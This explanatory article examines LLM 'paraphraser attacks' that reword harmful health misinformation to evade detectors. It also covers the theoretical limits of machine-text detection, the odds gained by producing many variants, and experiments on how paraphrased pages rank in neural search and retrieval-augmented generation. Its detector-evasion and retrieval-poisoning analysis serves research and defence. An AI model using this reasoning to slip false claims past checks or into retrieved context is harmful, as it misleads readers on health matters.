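# Paraphraser attacks: rewording harmful text to evade detectors, and its effect on search ranking

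## What a paraphraser attack is

In a paraphraser attack, the attacker uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to reword an existing passage of false or harmful text. The LLM changes the words, their order and the style but keeps the claim. The attacker can then spread several versions of the same claim, and automatic checks may miss some of them.

The definition of a paraphraser attack comes from research on health questions that people put to search engines. In that field, a harmful document is relevant to a query but gives a wrong answer that could hurt a reader who believed it. A helpful document is relevant, correct and credible. A document's stance is the side it takes on the question, for example that a treatment works. A paraphraser attack rewords a harmful document without changing its stance.

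Rewording a harmful document may get it past automatic checks and may also move it up or down in search results, but knowing whether one happens does not tell us whether the other does.

### Where the definition comes from

A paraphraser attack stylistically rephrases a harmful passage to "improve its variability and reduce the likelihood of detection". This definition comes from *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published at an information-retrieval conference in Xi'an in December 2025. The paper compares a new method with four existing ones, including the paraphraser.

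Variability here means more documents that make the same claim. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) reused the attack documents and counted 193 from the paraphraser for one set of health questions and 229 for another. The two sets contained only 121 and 175 human-written harmful documents, so some of these must have been paraphrased more than once, unless the paraphraser also used passages from outside the sets.

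Bigdeli and colleagues credit the technique to three earlier papers, and the credit fits unevenly.

The closest match is *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (Das and Dodge, 2025). Das and Dodge took two collections of true and false statements, one about COVID-19 and one of claims by politicians, had three language models paraphrase them, and ran 17 fake-news detectors on the text before and after. They did not assume whether paraphrasing would help or hurt detection, and their results differed between the two collections.

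Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, studied how LLM-generated news fares in systems that recommend articles to readers. They found that it eroded the lead of real news over fake news. Paraphrasing is the lowest of their three levels of LLM involvement in writing a news item. They did not test whether the paraphrases escaped detection.

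*Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2023) supports the general worry about LLMs and disinformation, but it is the weakest source here on paraphraser attacks and offers little evidence about them. The researchers had ten models write 1,200 news articles in support of 20 disinformation narratives, working from either a headline alone or a headline and a short summary. The task was to compose articles rather than reword existing ones, although the researchers noticed that the models sometimes paraphrased instead. They also chose not to try any attacks on the detectors they tested.

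### What rewording changes

Das and Dodge describe paraphrasing as producing text that differs from a reference in grammar and vocabulary while its meaning stays similar. A low-stakes falsehood shows what this involves. Take the claim that toothpaste cures pimples:

> Toothpaste cures pimples overnight because it dries out the skin.

And a rewording:

> A dab of toothpaste dries the face, so spots are gone by morning.

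The original sentence has ten words and the paraphrase has thirteen. They share three words, "toothpaste", "dries" and "the", but none of the original's nine two-word sequences appears in the paraphrase. A reader would still get the same false belief from either sentence.

Older measures of textual similarity, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count shared words and word sequences, so they would rate these two sentences as nearly unrelated. Newer measures use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to words or texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists u and v is cosine similarity, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which reaches 1 when they point in the same direction.

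Das and Dodge chose BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, by cosine similarity, and averages the similarity of these matches. It then does the same in the opposite direction and combines the two averages into one score. This lets it count "pimples" and "spots" as a near match, which a count of identical words would miss.

A high similarity score doesn't prove that a paraphrase kept the original's full meaning. Das and Dodge found paraphrases that got high BERTScore ratings even though their sentiment had shifted. Human checks are more reassuring. Hu and colleagues asked three annotators whether each of 400 sampled machine-made news items described the same event as its human-written source. All the sampled paraphrases did. When the models had more freedom and composed items from a title and the main content, 92% of one model's items and 90%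 of the other's did. But this test is loose, because two articles can report the same event and differ a good deal in how firmly they assert a claim about it.

### Four kinds of detector

A detector is any automatic check that flags a text. There are at least four kinds, and rewording affects each differently.

Detectors that look for a match with known content are the most vulnerable to paraphrasing. Suppose a website has removed the first toothpaste sentence and keeps a record of it to block copies. An exact comparison fails as soon as one word changes. A comparison by shared words would probably fail too, because the two sentences share three words out of ten. A comparison by embeddings should still catch the rewording, because the meaning has hardly changed.

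Rewording a claim should not change the verdict of a detector of falsehood or harm. Ideally, a fact-checking system would isolate the claim, compare it with medical evidence and reach the same verdict on both sentences, since both make the same false claim that toothpaste is a cure. But according to Das and Dodge, current fake-news detectors rely on human judgements, on features of the content such as vocabulary, grammar and sentiment, and on the way an item spreads through a network. A classifier that has learned the typical wording of false news can change its verdict when only the wording changes. Network features are also of little use on a new rewording, because it has no history of spreading.

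Machine-text detectors, by contrast, judge whether a language model wrote a text, whatever the text says, so the falsehood about toothpaste is irrelevant to them. The attack can backfire if a person wrote the original passage, because rewording turns it into machine text that the detector can detect. If a machine wrote the original, the paraphraser replaces one model's typical wording with another's, which could make the text easier or harder to detect.

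Some machine-text detectors rely on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model assigns a probability to each word, given the words before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. If every word in a passage had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Lower values mean more predictable wording, which LLMs tend to produce because they build sentences out of likely words.

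Machine-text detectors typically output a score, and texts above a chosen cut-off count as machine-written. Researchers often report AUROC because it doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a detector scores a random machine-written text above a random human-written one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Vykopal and colleagues tested detectors on their 1,200 generated articles and 73 human-written fake news articles, and AUROC ranged from 0.97 down to 0.25. At 0.25, the worst detector usually scored the human-written article higher than the machine-written one.

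AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, which is both a strength and a weakness. One of the detectors that Vykopal and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.93 but worked best with a cut-off of 0.99. At 0.5, it would have flagged more texts, probably including more human-written ones. Several ready-made detectors worked best with cut-offs close to 0 or 1, and Vykopal and colleagues point out that people often deploy such tools without adjusting them.

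The fourth kind of detector is a language model asked to judge a document. Bigdeli and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each document was adversarial, and reported the detection pass rate, which is the share of attack documents that the model did not flag. This kind of detector has no single criterion. It might flag the toothpaste sentence because the claim is false, because the tone is too confident, or because the phrasing resembles machine output. A pass rate from GPT-4o is therefore a poor guide to how the same document would fare against a database of known falsehoods or a dedicated machine-text detector. The pass rate also doesn't measure false alarms, and it would be 100% for every attack if the detector never flagged anything.

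### Neighbouring attacks

Bigdeli and colleagues compared five ways of producing harmful documents with an LLM. They differ mainly in what the model has to start from.

| Attack | Starting material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser | A harmful document on the question | The same claim in different words |
| Rewriter | A harmful document on the question | The same claim, reworded to be more convincing |
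| Fact inversion | A helpful document on the question | A document whose correct statements have become false |
| Liar | The question, a description of it and an assigned wrong stance | A new document, written from scratch |
| Few-shot generation | A few harmful documents as examples | A new document that imitates them |

Fact inversion would, for example, turn a dermatologist's page explaining that toothpaste irritates the skin into one that recommends it. The liar attack needs no source page. Bigdeli and colleagues' own method, few-shot generation, uses examples about either the same question or unrelated ones. With unrelated examples, the model could write about toothpaste after seeing only harmful documents about other remedies.

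The paraphraser is much harder to distinguish from the rewriter. Both start from a harmful document and keep its stance. Amirshahi and colleagues describe the rewriter's output as "stylistically distinct but stance-consistent", which also fits a paraphrase. The two differ in purpose, since the paraphraser is meant to produce variety and evade detection, while the rewriter is meant to persuade.

Paraphrasing is still worth distinguishing from rewriting a text to make it more convincing. Hu and colleagues put the two at successive levels, and they expect the second to change the style markedly and the content somewhat. In their published example, a story about royal etiquette, the paraphrase rewords nearly every phrase but lists the same rules in the same order. Going to bed becomes retiring for the night, and a bizarre rule becomes a peculiar one. The more convincing version also lists the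 rules, but adds official-sounding talk of protocols and obligations. For real news they used only paraphrasing, because the freer methods might have altered the facts and made a true story false.

Results for one attack may not apply to another. A finding about "LLM-generated misinformation" in general may be based on documents that a model wrote from scratch, which have no original wording for an attacker to disguise.

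### How a ranker scores a document

Search engines traditionally matched the words of a query against the words of a page. Many now use a neural ranking model, or ranker, a neural network that scores how well each document answers a query and orders the documents by score. Bigdeli and colleagues tested four rankers of two types.

Two of them, MonoBERT and MonoT5, process the query and the document together, so they can relate each word of the query to each word of the document, and output a single relevance score. The other two rankers use OpenAI's embedding models to turn the query and the document into separate embeddings, and the score is the similarity between the two. This takes less computation at scale because a search engine can compute the embeddings of its documents in advance.

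To score long documents, Bigdeli and colleagues cut each one into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a new chunk starting every 256 tokens, and gave the document the score of its best chunk. A long page can therefore rank high because of a single passage that answers the query well, and rewording the rest of the page doesn't change its rank unless another chunk then scores higher than the one with that passage.

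None of this measures truth. For the query "does toothpaste cure pimples", a page that wrongly answers yes can be as relevant as one that correctly answers no. It is also not obvious why rewording should help a page's ranking. The original toothpaste sentence contains the word "pimples" and the rewording has only "spots", so a search engine that matches words would score the rewording lower. A neural ranker should recognise the synonym, but it might not give both versions the same score. However, Hu and colleagues associate lower perplexity with better positions in news recommendation, and LLM rewording tends to lower perplexity, so rewording could raise the ranking. The definition alone doesn't show which effect is stronger.

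The paraphraser attack aims to evade a detector, and its definition includes no ranker or ranking goal. By contrast, Bigdeli and colleagues write the goal of their own method, few-shot generation, as an inequality: the ranker's score for the harmful document must exceed its score for every helpful document on the same query. In their experiments, the paraphraser's documents mostly ranked poorly. Attacks that researchers build specifically to raise a document's rank form a separate family, which Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) survey in *Led to Mislead*. Those attacks aim to promote the document, but they must also escape notice.

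Search rank also affects which documents reach a language model in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where the model answers a user's question from retrieved documents. As Amirshahi and colleagues describe it, a retrieval component ranks the documents in a large collection and passes only the top few to the model. A reworded document that escapes every detector but ranks far down will never reach the model, and few people will scroll far enough to see it. Even a top-ranked document does no harm if a detector removes it beforehand.

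## What theory says about rewording and detection

Theoretical work on rewording deals mainly with detectors of machine-generated text. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved an upper limit on how well any such detector can perform. The limit depends on how much machine writing differs from human writing, so rewording that makes machine text more like human text lowers the limit for every detector, including future ones.

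### The ceiling on machine-text detectors

The bound uses a measure of difference called total variation distance, or TV. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains it with two lotteries over all possible texts. One lottery draws a text as a person might write it, and the other draws a text as a machine might. If H(x) and M(x) are the chances of drawing text x in the human and machine lotteries, then

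TV = ½ Σ |H(x) − M(x)| = 1 − Σ min(H(x), M(x))

The last sum is the overlap between the two probability distributions. Total variation distance (TV) is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no text can come from both.

Suppose there were only three possible sentences about toothpaste. People write them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and a machine writes them 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. Adding the smaller of the two probabilities for each sentence gives an overlap of 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the total variation distance (TV) is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

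*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) uses an equivalent definition, in which TV is the largest gap between the probabilities that the human and machine text distributions give to any set of texts. At any cut-off, the share of machine texts that a detector flags is its true positive rate (TPR), and the share of human texts it flags is its false positive rate (FPR). These are the probabilities that the two distributions give to the set of flagged texts, so the gap between them cannot exceed TV, and TPR ≤ FPR + TV.

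AUROC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the cut-off moves. Both rates run from 0 to 1, so the plot is a square with an area of 1. The inequality keeps the curve out of a triangle in the top left corner, whose two shorter sides are each 1 − TV long. Subtracting the triangle gives

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. With a TV of 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875.

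| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine texts a detector can catch if it flags 1% of human texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The last column matters more to someone who might face a false accusation. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a detector that catches 90% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones needs a TV of at least 0.89. An overlap of more than 11% therefore rules out such a detector.

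Even the best possible detector may fall short of the limit. In the toothpaste example, its AUROC is 0.63, while the limit is 0.68. Sadasivan and colleagues show that a detector can reach the limit for some pairs of probability distributions, so TV alone cannot give a tighter one.

Nobody can measure TV for real writing, because there are far too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues simplified the problem by sorting the vocabulary into five groups and replacing each token with its group's label. They then estimated the TV between human web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The estimated TV fell as the models got larger. This is weak evidence for the team's assumption that more advanced models write more like people, because grouping tokens can only hide differences. The true distances could be much larger and might not follow the same trend.

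Schnell also notes that a mathematician, a schoolchild and a scientist writing in a second language produce different distributions of text, and that a model's output changes with its version and instructions. The ceiling on detection therefore depends on which human writing is compared with which model output.

### Why rewording should lower the ceiling

Sadasivan and colleagues apply the bound to paraphrasing by considering only texts that mean roughly the same thing. They compare the distribution of a paraphraser's versions of a passage with the distribution of versions that people would write. The closer the two distributions are, the lower the limit on how well any detector can tell them apart.

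Paraphrasing is likely to bring machine text closer to human text, because machine-text detectors rely on a language model's typical wording and rewording removes some of it. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) similarly argues that paraphrasing can make machine text more fluent and human-like, which leaves a detector with less evidence.

But rewording isn't mathematically guaranteed to lower TV. Running both human and machine text through the same paraphraser could not raise TV, because treating both alike cannot add to the difference between them. An attacker, however, rewords only the machine text, and the paraphraser is usually a language model with its own patterns. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, found that a paraphraser can leave its own signature on a text. After paraphrasing, some detectors had a higher AUROC but caught fewer machine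 texts at a strict cut-off.

The argument also applies only if a machine wrote the original. If a person wrote it, rewording tends to make detection more likely, and a low TV only limits the size of the increase.

### What a detector gains from seeing many texts

The bound applies to a detector that classifies one text at a time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that detectors can often use several texts from the same source, such as all the posts from one social media account, and that small differences add up across those texts.

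For example, suppose one coin lands heads 55% of the time and another lands heads 45% of the time, so the TV between them is 0.1. Someone who guesses which coin was tossed after seeing a single toss will be right 55% of the time. After 100 tosses of the same coin, guessing by the majority is right about 84% of the time, and after 1,000 tosses it is almost always right.

The same holds for texts. If a detector sees n independent texts that all come from one lottery, the TV between the two possible collections grows with n and approaches 1, as long as the lotteries are not identical. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that the number of texts needed grows in proportion to

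(1/δ²) · log(1/(1 − ε))

where δ is the TV for a single text and ε is the AUROC that the detector should reach. Halving δ quadruples the number of texts. Raising the target from 0.9 to 0.99 only doubles it. The formula gives a rate of growth and not an exact count.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea by giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one. Its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97, a surprisingly large jump. If the classifier's scores followed a bell curve, adding the scores of two independent texts would raise the AUROC to only about 0.81, so something other than the second text may have helped. Less surprisingly, they found that longer texts are easier to detect, even after paraphrasing.

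Sadasivan and colleagues object that the texts are rarely independent and that a detector often has only one. For example, a teacher cannot ask a student to write the same assignment ten times. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent texts, which shows that detection is still possible but requires more texts. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* adds that the result for independent texts assumes complete knowledge of the probability distributions of human and AI text, which no real detector has. Schnell sees no contradiction between the two groups' results, because Sadasivan's describes what happens as the distributions move closer together, while Chakraborty's describes how well a detector can use the remaining difference when it has more text.

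Producing many variants of a text can make a paraphraser attack easier to detect. Each variant may look human on its own, but a platform that examines 200 of them together has far more evidence that a machine wrote them. The platform must first know which texts belong together, which is easy if one account posts them all. If they are spread over many accounts, the platform has to group texts by meaning, and the group may then include texts by people who sincerely hold the same false belief. Even a confident detection would only show that a machine wrote the texts, and many harmless texts are also machine-written.

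### Why the bound does not carry over to falsehood or harm

The inequality holds for any two kinds of text, including harmless and harmful text as well as human and machine text. But the argument that rewording lowers the limit on detection doesn't apply to harmless and harmful text.

A person or a machine could have written "Toothpaste cures pimples overnight", so the sentence falls in the overlap between the human and machine distributions, and no detector can be certain of its origin from the words alone. But the claim is false whoever wrote it. If a text counts as harmful purely because of what it claims, no text can be both harmful and harmless. The total variation distance (TV) between those two classes is then 1, so the ceiling on AUROC is also 1, and a faithful paraphrase changes neither.

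The same reasoning applies to an individual detector. If its score depends only on the claim, a faithful paraphrase gets the same score as the original, so paraphrasing doesn't lower the detection rate at any cut-off.

This describes an ideal detector and doesn't prove that anyone can build one. Real detectors rely partly on style, which is a poor guide to truth. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. They had a language model add statements to news articles, labelled the statements true or false by hand, and trained a style-based detector to tell them apart. It was right 71% of the time. They then reversed statements in human-written articles by adding or removing words such as "not". With two such changes per article, the detector was right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Yet a detector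 of the same type could spot a single machine-written sentence in a human-written article with high accuracy.

Paraphrasing changes a statement's wording but keeps its claim, while adding "not" reverses the claim and leaves the wording almost intact. A detector that relies on style will tend to miss the negation and respond too strongly to the paraphrase.

Paraphrasing can therefore test how much a falsehood detector relies on style. Suppose a detector flags 90% of a set of false statements and 70% of their faithful paraphrases. The claims are the same, so the loss of 20 percentage points must come from the wording. A gain would also indicate reliance on style. The test only works if the paraphrases are faithful. If some weaken the claim, a changed result may be correct.

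### The arithmetic of many variants

Producing many variants can help an attacker even if no single variant is harder to detect than the original. Suppose a detector flags each variant with probability p, independently of the others. It flags all n variants with probability pⁿ, so at least one passes with probability 1 − pⁿ. If p is 0.8, one variant has a 20% chance of passing, while the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

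But the variants are not independent, because they make the same claim, share key terms and often come from the same paraphraser. A fact-checking system will probably catch most versions of the claim that toothpaste cures pimples if it has information refuting it, and will probably miss most of them otherwise.

*How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) offers a way to describe the effect of rewording, though it studied models answering everyday reasoning problems, not detectors. The researchers collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 problems. They divide the variation in a model's correctness into two parts: variation among paraphrases of the same problem, which comes from the wording, and variation between problems, which comes from differences in difficulty. In one of their illustrations, a model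 is right 80% of the time overall but gets either every paraphrase of a problem right or every one wrong, so none of the variation comes from wording.

A detector that behaved like this would flag either all the variants of a passage or none. The table compares it with the independent case and with an intermediate case, in which the detector always flags variants of half the passages and flags each variant of the other half with probability 0.6. All three flag 80% of variants overall.

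| Number of variants | Chance that at least one passes: independent | In between | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% | 20% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% | 20% |

If some passages are easier to detect than others, using the average p in the formula always overstates the attacker's gain from having several variants. The all-or-nothing case is probably too extreme as well, because none of the models that Srikanth and colleagues tested was fully consistent across paraphrases.

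In all three cases, an average of 20 out of every 100 variants pass. A detection pass rate therefore doesn't measure how much an attacker gains from variety. To measure that, researchers would have to report results separately for each original passage.

Multiple variants also give the defender more chances to detect the text. If a detector has an 80% chance of flagging each of five variants, independently of the others, it will flag at least one more than 99.9% of the time. A platform could then search for other texts with the same meaning as the one it caught. Correlation between detections also weakens this advantage, and if the detector flags either all five variants or none, the chance stays at 80%.

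### Changing the wording while keeping the meaning

An attacker who changes only a few words leaves much of the original for a detector to recognise, but heavier rewording is more likely to alter the claim. For example, changing a claim that toothpaste cures pimples to "Toothpaste may dry out some pimples" alters the wording more than swapping synonyms would, but the new sentence no longer promises a cure. An attack that removes the harmful claim has failed, even if no detector flags the text.

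Sadasivan and colleagues asked people to rate how well repeated paraphrases kept the content of 20 machine-written passages. For two paraphrasing models, 70% and 83% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. However, a 4 allowed for differences in minor factual details, and they put the share of perfect scores at only 35%. In one of their examples, a report on Ireland's under-19 women's football team, the text was still fluent by the third round of paraphrasing, but the team had become Northern Irish and its wins over Bulgaria and Greece had become wins over Spain and Scotland. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports that similarity in meaning fell to 0.68 after eight rounds, and describes the text quality at that point as severely degraded.

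Requiring each new version to keep the meaning limits this drift but leaves fewer wordings to choose from. In *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) proved that, under certain assumptions, repeatedly rewording machine text while preserving its meaning moves it towards human writing, and that stricter rules about which changes to accept can slow this.

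## Search experiments with paraphrased harmful documents

Bigdeli and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase harmful health pages, then measured how often four neural rankers placed the paraphrases above helpful pages on the same question. The paraphrases often outranked fewer than half of the helpful pages, and in many cases they did worse than the original harmful pages.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o whether it would flag the paraphrases. They don't report testing the originals this way, so their results can't show whether paraphrasing helps a harmful page escape detection.

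### The questions and their labels

The questions and pages come from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups run their search systems on a shared set of questions and documents, and human assessors judge the results. Bigdeli and colleagues used the 2020 and 2021 editions of its Health Misinformation Track. They say no other collection pairs questions with helpful and harmful documents that people have labelled for relevance, correctness and credibility.

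*Overview of the TREC 2020 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Rizvi and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of news from the first four months of 2020 and a set of questions about whether a treatment can cause, prevent, worsen, cure or help COVID-19. One question asks whether gargling salt water can prevent the disease. Each question has a yes or no answer, based on the question writer's understanding of the medical consensus at the time. A page that contradicts the answer counts as misinformation, but a page that repeats a false claim to debunk it does not.

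TREC's answers are more recent than the news articles they are used to judge. Its sample question is whether ibuprofen can worsen COVID-19, and the answer is no, although some people suggested early in the pandemic that it might. An article that reported this suggestion could count as harmful even if the reporter described the evidence fairly. Some of the harmful documents may therefore be ordinary journalism that became outdated, and may not look much like deliberate disinformation.

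The 2021 edition covers medical treatments in general. *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, describes a collection of over a billion English web pages from April 2019 and 50 questions, such as "Should I apply ice to a burn?" (the answer is no). The assessors had time for only 35 of the questions. Without consulting the official answer, they graded how useful each page was, whether it supported or discouraged the treatment, and how credible it was. The organisers then worked out which pages were correct and gave each page a single value from −3 to 12.

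| Value | Answer | Credibility | Role in the paraphrasing study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 12 | Correct | Excellent | Helpful |
| 9 and 10 | Correct | Good | Helpful |
| 7 and 8 | Correct | Low or not judged | Left out |
| 1 to 6 | Neutral or not judged | Any | Left out |
| 0 | Not judged, because the page was not useful | Not judged | Left out |
| −1 | Incorrect | Low or not judged | Left out |
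| −2 | Incorrect | Good | Harmful |
| −3 | Incorrect | Excellent | Harmful |

An incorrect page gets a lower value the more credible it looks, presumably because readers are more likely to believe it. Bigdeli and colleagues took the most credible incorrect pages first. For 2020, which has a simpler scale, they used only harmful pages that the assessors had found credible. Their paraphrases therefore started from credible-looking pages, and the results may not apply to crude spam.

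The experiments used up to ten helpful and ten harmful pages for each question and excluded questions that lacked either kind. That left 22 of the 46 questions from 2020 and 27 of the 35 from 2021. Amirshahi and colleagues, who later gave the same documents to language models as context for answers, list the totals.

| | TREC 2020 | TREC 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions used | 22 | 27 |
| Helpful documents | 193 | 229 |
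| Harmful documents | 121 | 175 |
| Helpful documents per question, on average | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| Harmful documents per question, on average | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Paraphrases | 193 | 229 |

Harmful pages can rank well without any rewording. BM25 is a standard formula that scores pages by the query words they contain. Clarke and colleagues compared its search results from the 2021 collection with an ideal ordering of the helpful pages and with a similar ordering of the harmful ones. The agreement was 0.122 for the helpful pages and 0.144 for the harmful pages. When one research group re-sorted BM25's results with a neural ranker from the same family as MonoT5, agreement rose to 0.195 for the helpful pages, but it also rose slightly for the harmful ones, to 0.153.

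### From harmful page to ranked paraphrase

Bigdeli and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases, with a single prompt for the whole method. They generated one paraphrase for each helpful document. Helpful documents outnumbered harmful originals, so there were more paraphrases than originals, with an average of 1.6 per harmful original from 2020 and 1.3 per harmful original from 2021.

Individual questions could differ widely from these averages. A question with ten helpful pages and one harmful page would need ten paraphrases of that harmful page. Bigdeli and colleagues don't explain how they shared out the originals in such cases.

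Each search combined the short query a person might type, such as "put ice on a burn", with the full question. Four rankers scored each document by its highest-scoring 512-token chunk. MonoBERT and MonoT5 were trained for ranking, while the two OpenAI embedding models, text-embedding-ada-002 and text-embedding-3-small, had no special training for it.

The rankers only had to sort a small pool of pages that people had already judged relevant. Many real search engines first use a fast method like BM25 to pick candidates from a huge collection, then use a slower neural ranker to order them. A paraphrase that lost the query's words might not be picked as a candidate, so rewording could hurt the attacker at a step the experiment left out.

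### Mean Help-Defeat Rate

Bigdeli and colleagues measured ranking success by the Mean Help-Defeat Rate (MHDR), the average share of helpful documents that an attack document outranks for the same query. For a query q with n helpful documents h₁ to hₙ, the rate for one attack document a is

HDR(q, a) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[R(q, a) > R(q, hᵢ)]

R is the ranker's score. The expression in square brackets counts as 1 if the attack document scores higher than the helpful one and as 0 if it doesn't. If the attack produced m documents for the query, a₁ to aₘ, then

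MHDR(q) = (1/m) Σⱼ HDR(q, aⱼ)

Suppose there are four helpful pages about toothpaste and pimples, and an attacker adds two paraphrases of a harmful page. One paraphrase outranks one of the helpful pages, a rate of 25%, and the other outranks three, a rate of 75%. The MHDR is the average of these rates, 50%.

MHDR is the chance that a random attack document outscores a random helpful document on the same question, with ties counted as defeats. It is closely related to AUROC. We would expect an MHDR of 50% if the ranker scored attack documents no differently from helpful ones, because when both groups' scores follow the same distribution, an attack document is as likely to win a comparison as to lose it.

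A document can have a fairly high MHDR and still rarely rank first. If a ranker orders one attack document and nine helpful ones at random, the attack document has a 50% chance of outranking any particular helpful document but only a 10% chance of outranking all nine. Bigdeli and colleagues formally define the attack's goal as outranking every helpful document, so MHDR, their main metric, is more lenient than their goal.

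MHDR also doesn't show how the documents are spread across the ranking. If one set of paraphrases always ranked in the middle, while half of another set ranked first and half ranked last, both sets would have an MHDR of 50%. The second set would probably do more damage, because people pay most attention to the top results.

To find out whether rewording helped, we have to compare the paraphrases' MHDR with that of their originals, not with 50%. If the originals had an MHDR of 30% and the paraphrases 40%, rewording would have raised the ranking, even though both groups usually lost to helpful pages. A fall from 65% to 55% would mean that rewording lowered the ranking, even though the paraphrases still won more often than they lost.

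### How the paraphrases ranked

Bigdeli and colleagues compared each attack's MHDR with those of the other attacks and the original harmful documents, for each ranker and collection. They summarise the results for the paraphraser and the rewriter together. Both had much lower values than the other attacks, often below 50%, and in many cases lower than the original harmful documents.

| Source of the harmful document | Mean Help-Defeat Rate |
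|---|---|
| Paraphraser | Often below 50%, and in many cases below the human-written originals |
| Rewriter | Often below 50%, and in many cases below the human-written originals |
| Fact inversion | 59% to 72% |
| Few-shot generation, with examples about unrelated questions | Up to 96.4% on TREC 2020 and 97.2% on TREC 2021 |
| Liar | Up to 99.2% |

The paraphraser's exact values appear only in charts. *Few-Shot Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models*, an anonymous version that the researchers submitted to the conference, describes the same results in the same terms. Bigdeli and colleagues have released their data and code, so other researchers could calculate the exact figures and, more usefully, compare each paraphrase with its original.

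According to the summary, the paraphrases did worse than the originals "in many cases", which implies that they didn't do worse in all eight comparisons (four rankers on two collections). The summary also doesn't give the size of the differences or separate the paraphraser's results from the rewriter's. The results show that rewording was not a reliable way to raise a harmful page's rank, but not that it always lowers the rank.

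In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi and colleagues describe all the generated documents as able to "routinely outrank" helpful pages. That is accurate for few-shot generation and the liar attack, but not for the paraphraser.

### Why newly written documents ranked higher

The liar attack and few-shot generation don't reword an existing page, so the model can devote the whole document to the question and state an answer plainly. Rankers score such documents highly. A paraphrase keeps the subject and emphasis of its original, so a faithful paraphrase of a long news story that mentions a COVID-19 remedy in its eighth paragraph will also be long and mention the remedy late. Bigdeli and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the large gap between the two groups.

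Paraphrases sometimes ranked below their own originals. One possible reason is that they lost words that appear in the query. Length may also have mattered, because a document gets the score of its best chunk, and a long document has more chances to contain a chunk that suits the query. If GPT-4o shortened the pages as it paraphrased them, the paraphrases would have had fewer chunks and probably lower scores. Bigdeli and colleagues don't report the lengths of the originals and paraphrases, so it's impossible to tell from their account how much length mattered.

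The results for fact inversion suggest that rewording by GPT-4o doesn't always hurt a document's ranking. Fact inversion starts from helpful documents, and MHDR compares the inverted versions with those same documents. If a question had n = 9 helpful documents, all with different scores, and GPT-4o reversed their facts without changing the scores, each inverted document would tie with its source. Ties count as defeats for the inverted document, so the MHDR would be (n − 1)/2n, or 44%. The actual values were 59% to 72%, so GPT-4o's versions must have tended to score higher than the pages they came from.

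Fact inversion raised the scores of helpful pages, while paraphrasing often failed to raise those of harmful ones. The difference may come from the instructions. Fact inversion focuses on statements related to the query, which could make the answer more prominent, while paraphrasing changes the style of the whole document. The helpful and harmful originals may also differ in length or subject. A fairer test would have GPT-4o paraphrase the helpful pages as well, leaving their facts intact. If their scores rose as much as under fact inversion, the rewording would explain the increase, rather than the reversed facts.

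Such a test would also help explain why the paraphraser results don't fit well with source bias, which is a ranker's tendency to score machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning.

Methods designed to raise a document's rank do so more effectively than plain paraphrasing. One example is EMPRA, an earlier attack by Bigdeli and the same co-authors, which modifies an existing document. According to Amirshahi and colleagues, it raises the document's rank and deceives neural rankers.

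### Did the paraphrases keep the harmful stance?

A document's ranking matters only if the document is still harmful. Bigdeli and colleagues asked GPT-4o to identify each generated document's stance and reported stance alignment, the share that took the intended harmful side. They don't describe any human check of GPT-4o's labels. As with MHDR, they give the paraphraser's stance score only in a chart and don't discuss it in the text.

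Paraphrases and the rewriter's documents should do well on this measure because both start from an original that already takes the harmful side. Few-shot generation has to write a new document that takes the harmful side, and it didn't always succeed. With examples about unrelated questions, GPT-4o's documents took the harmful side 67.9% of the time on TREC 2020 and 85.2% on TREC 2021. With examples about the same question, they did so 98.7% of the time on TREC 2021.

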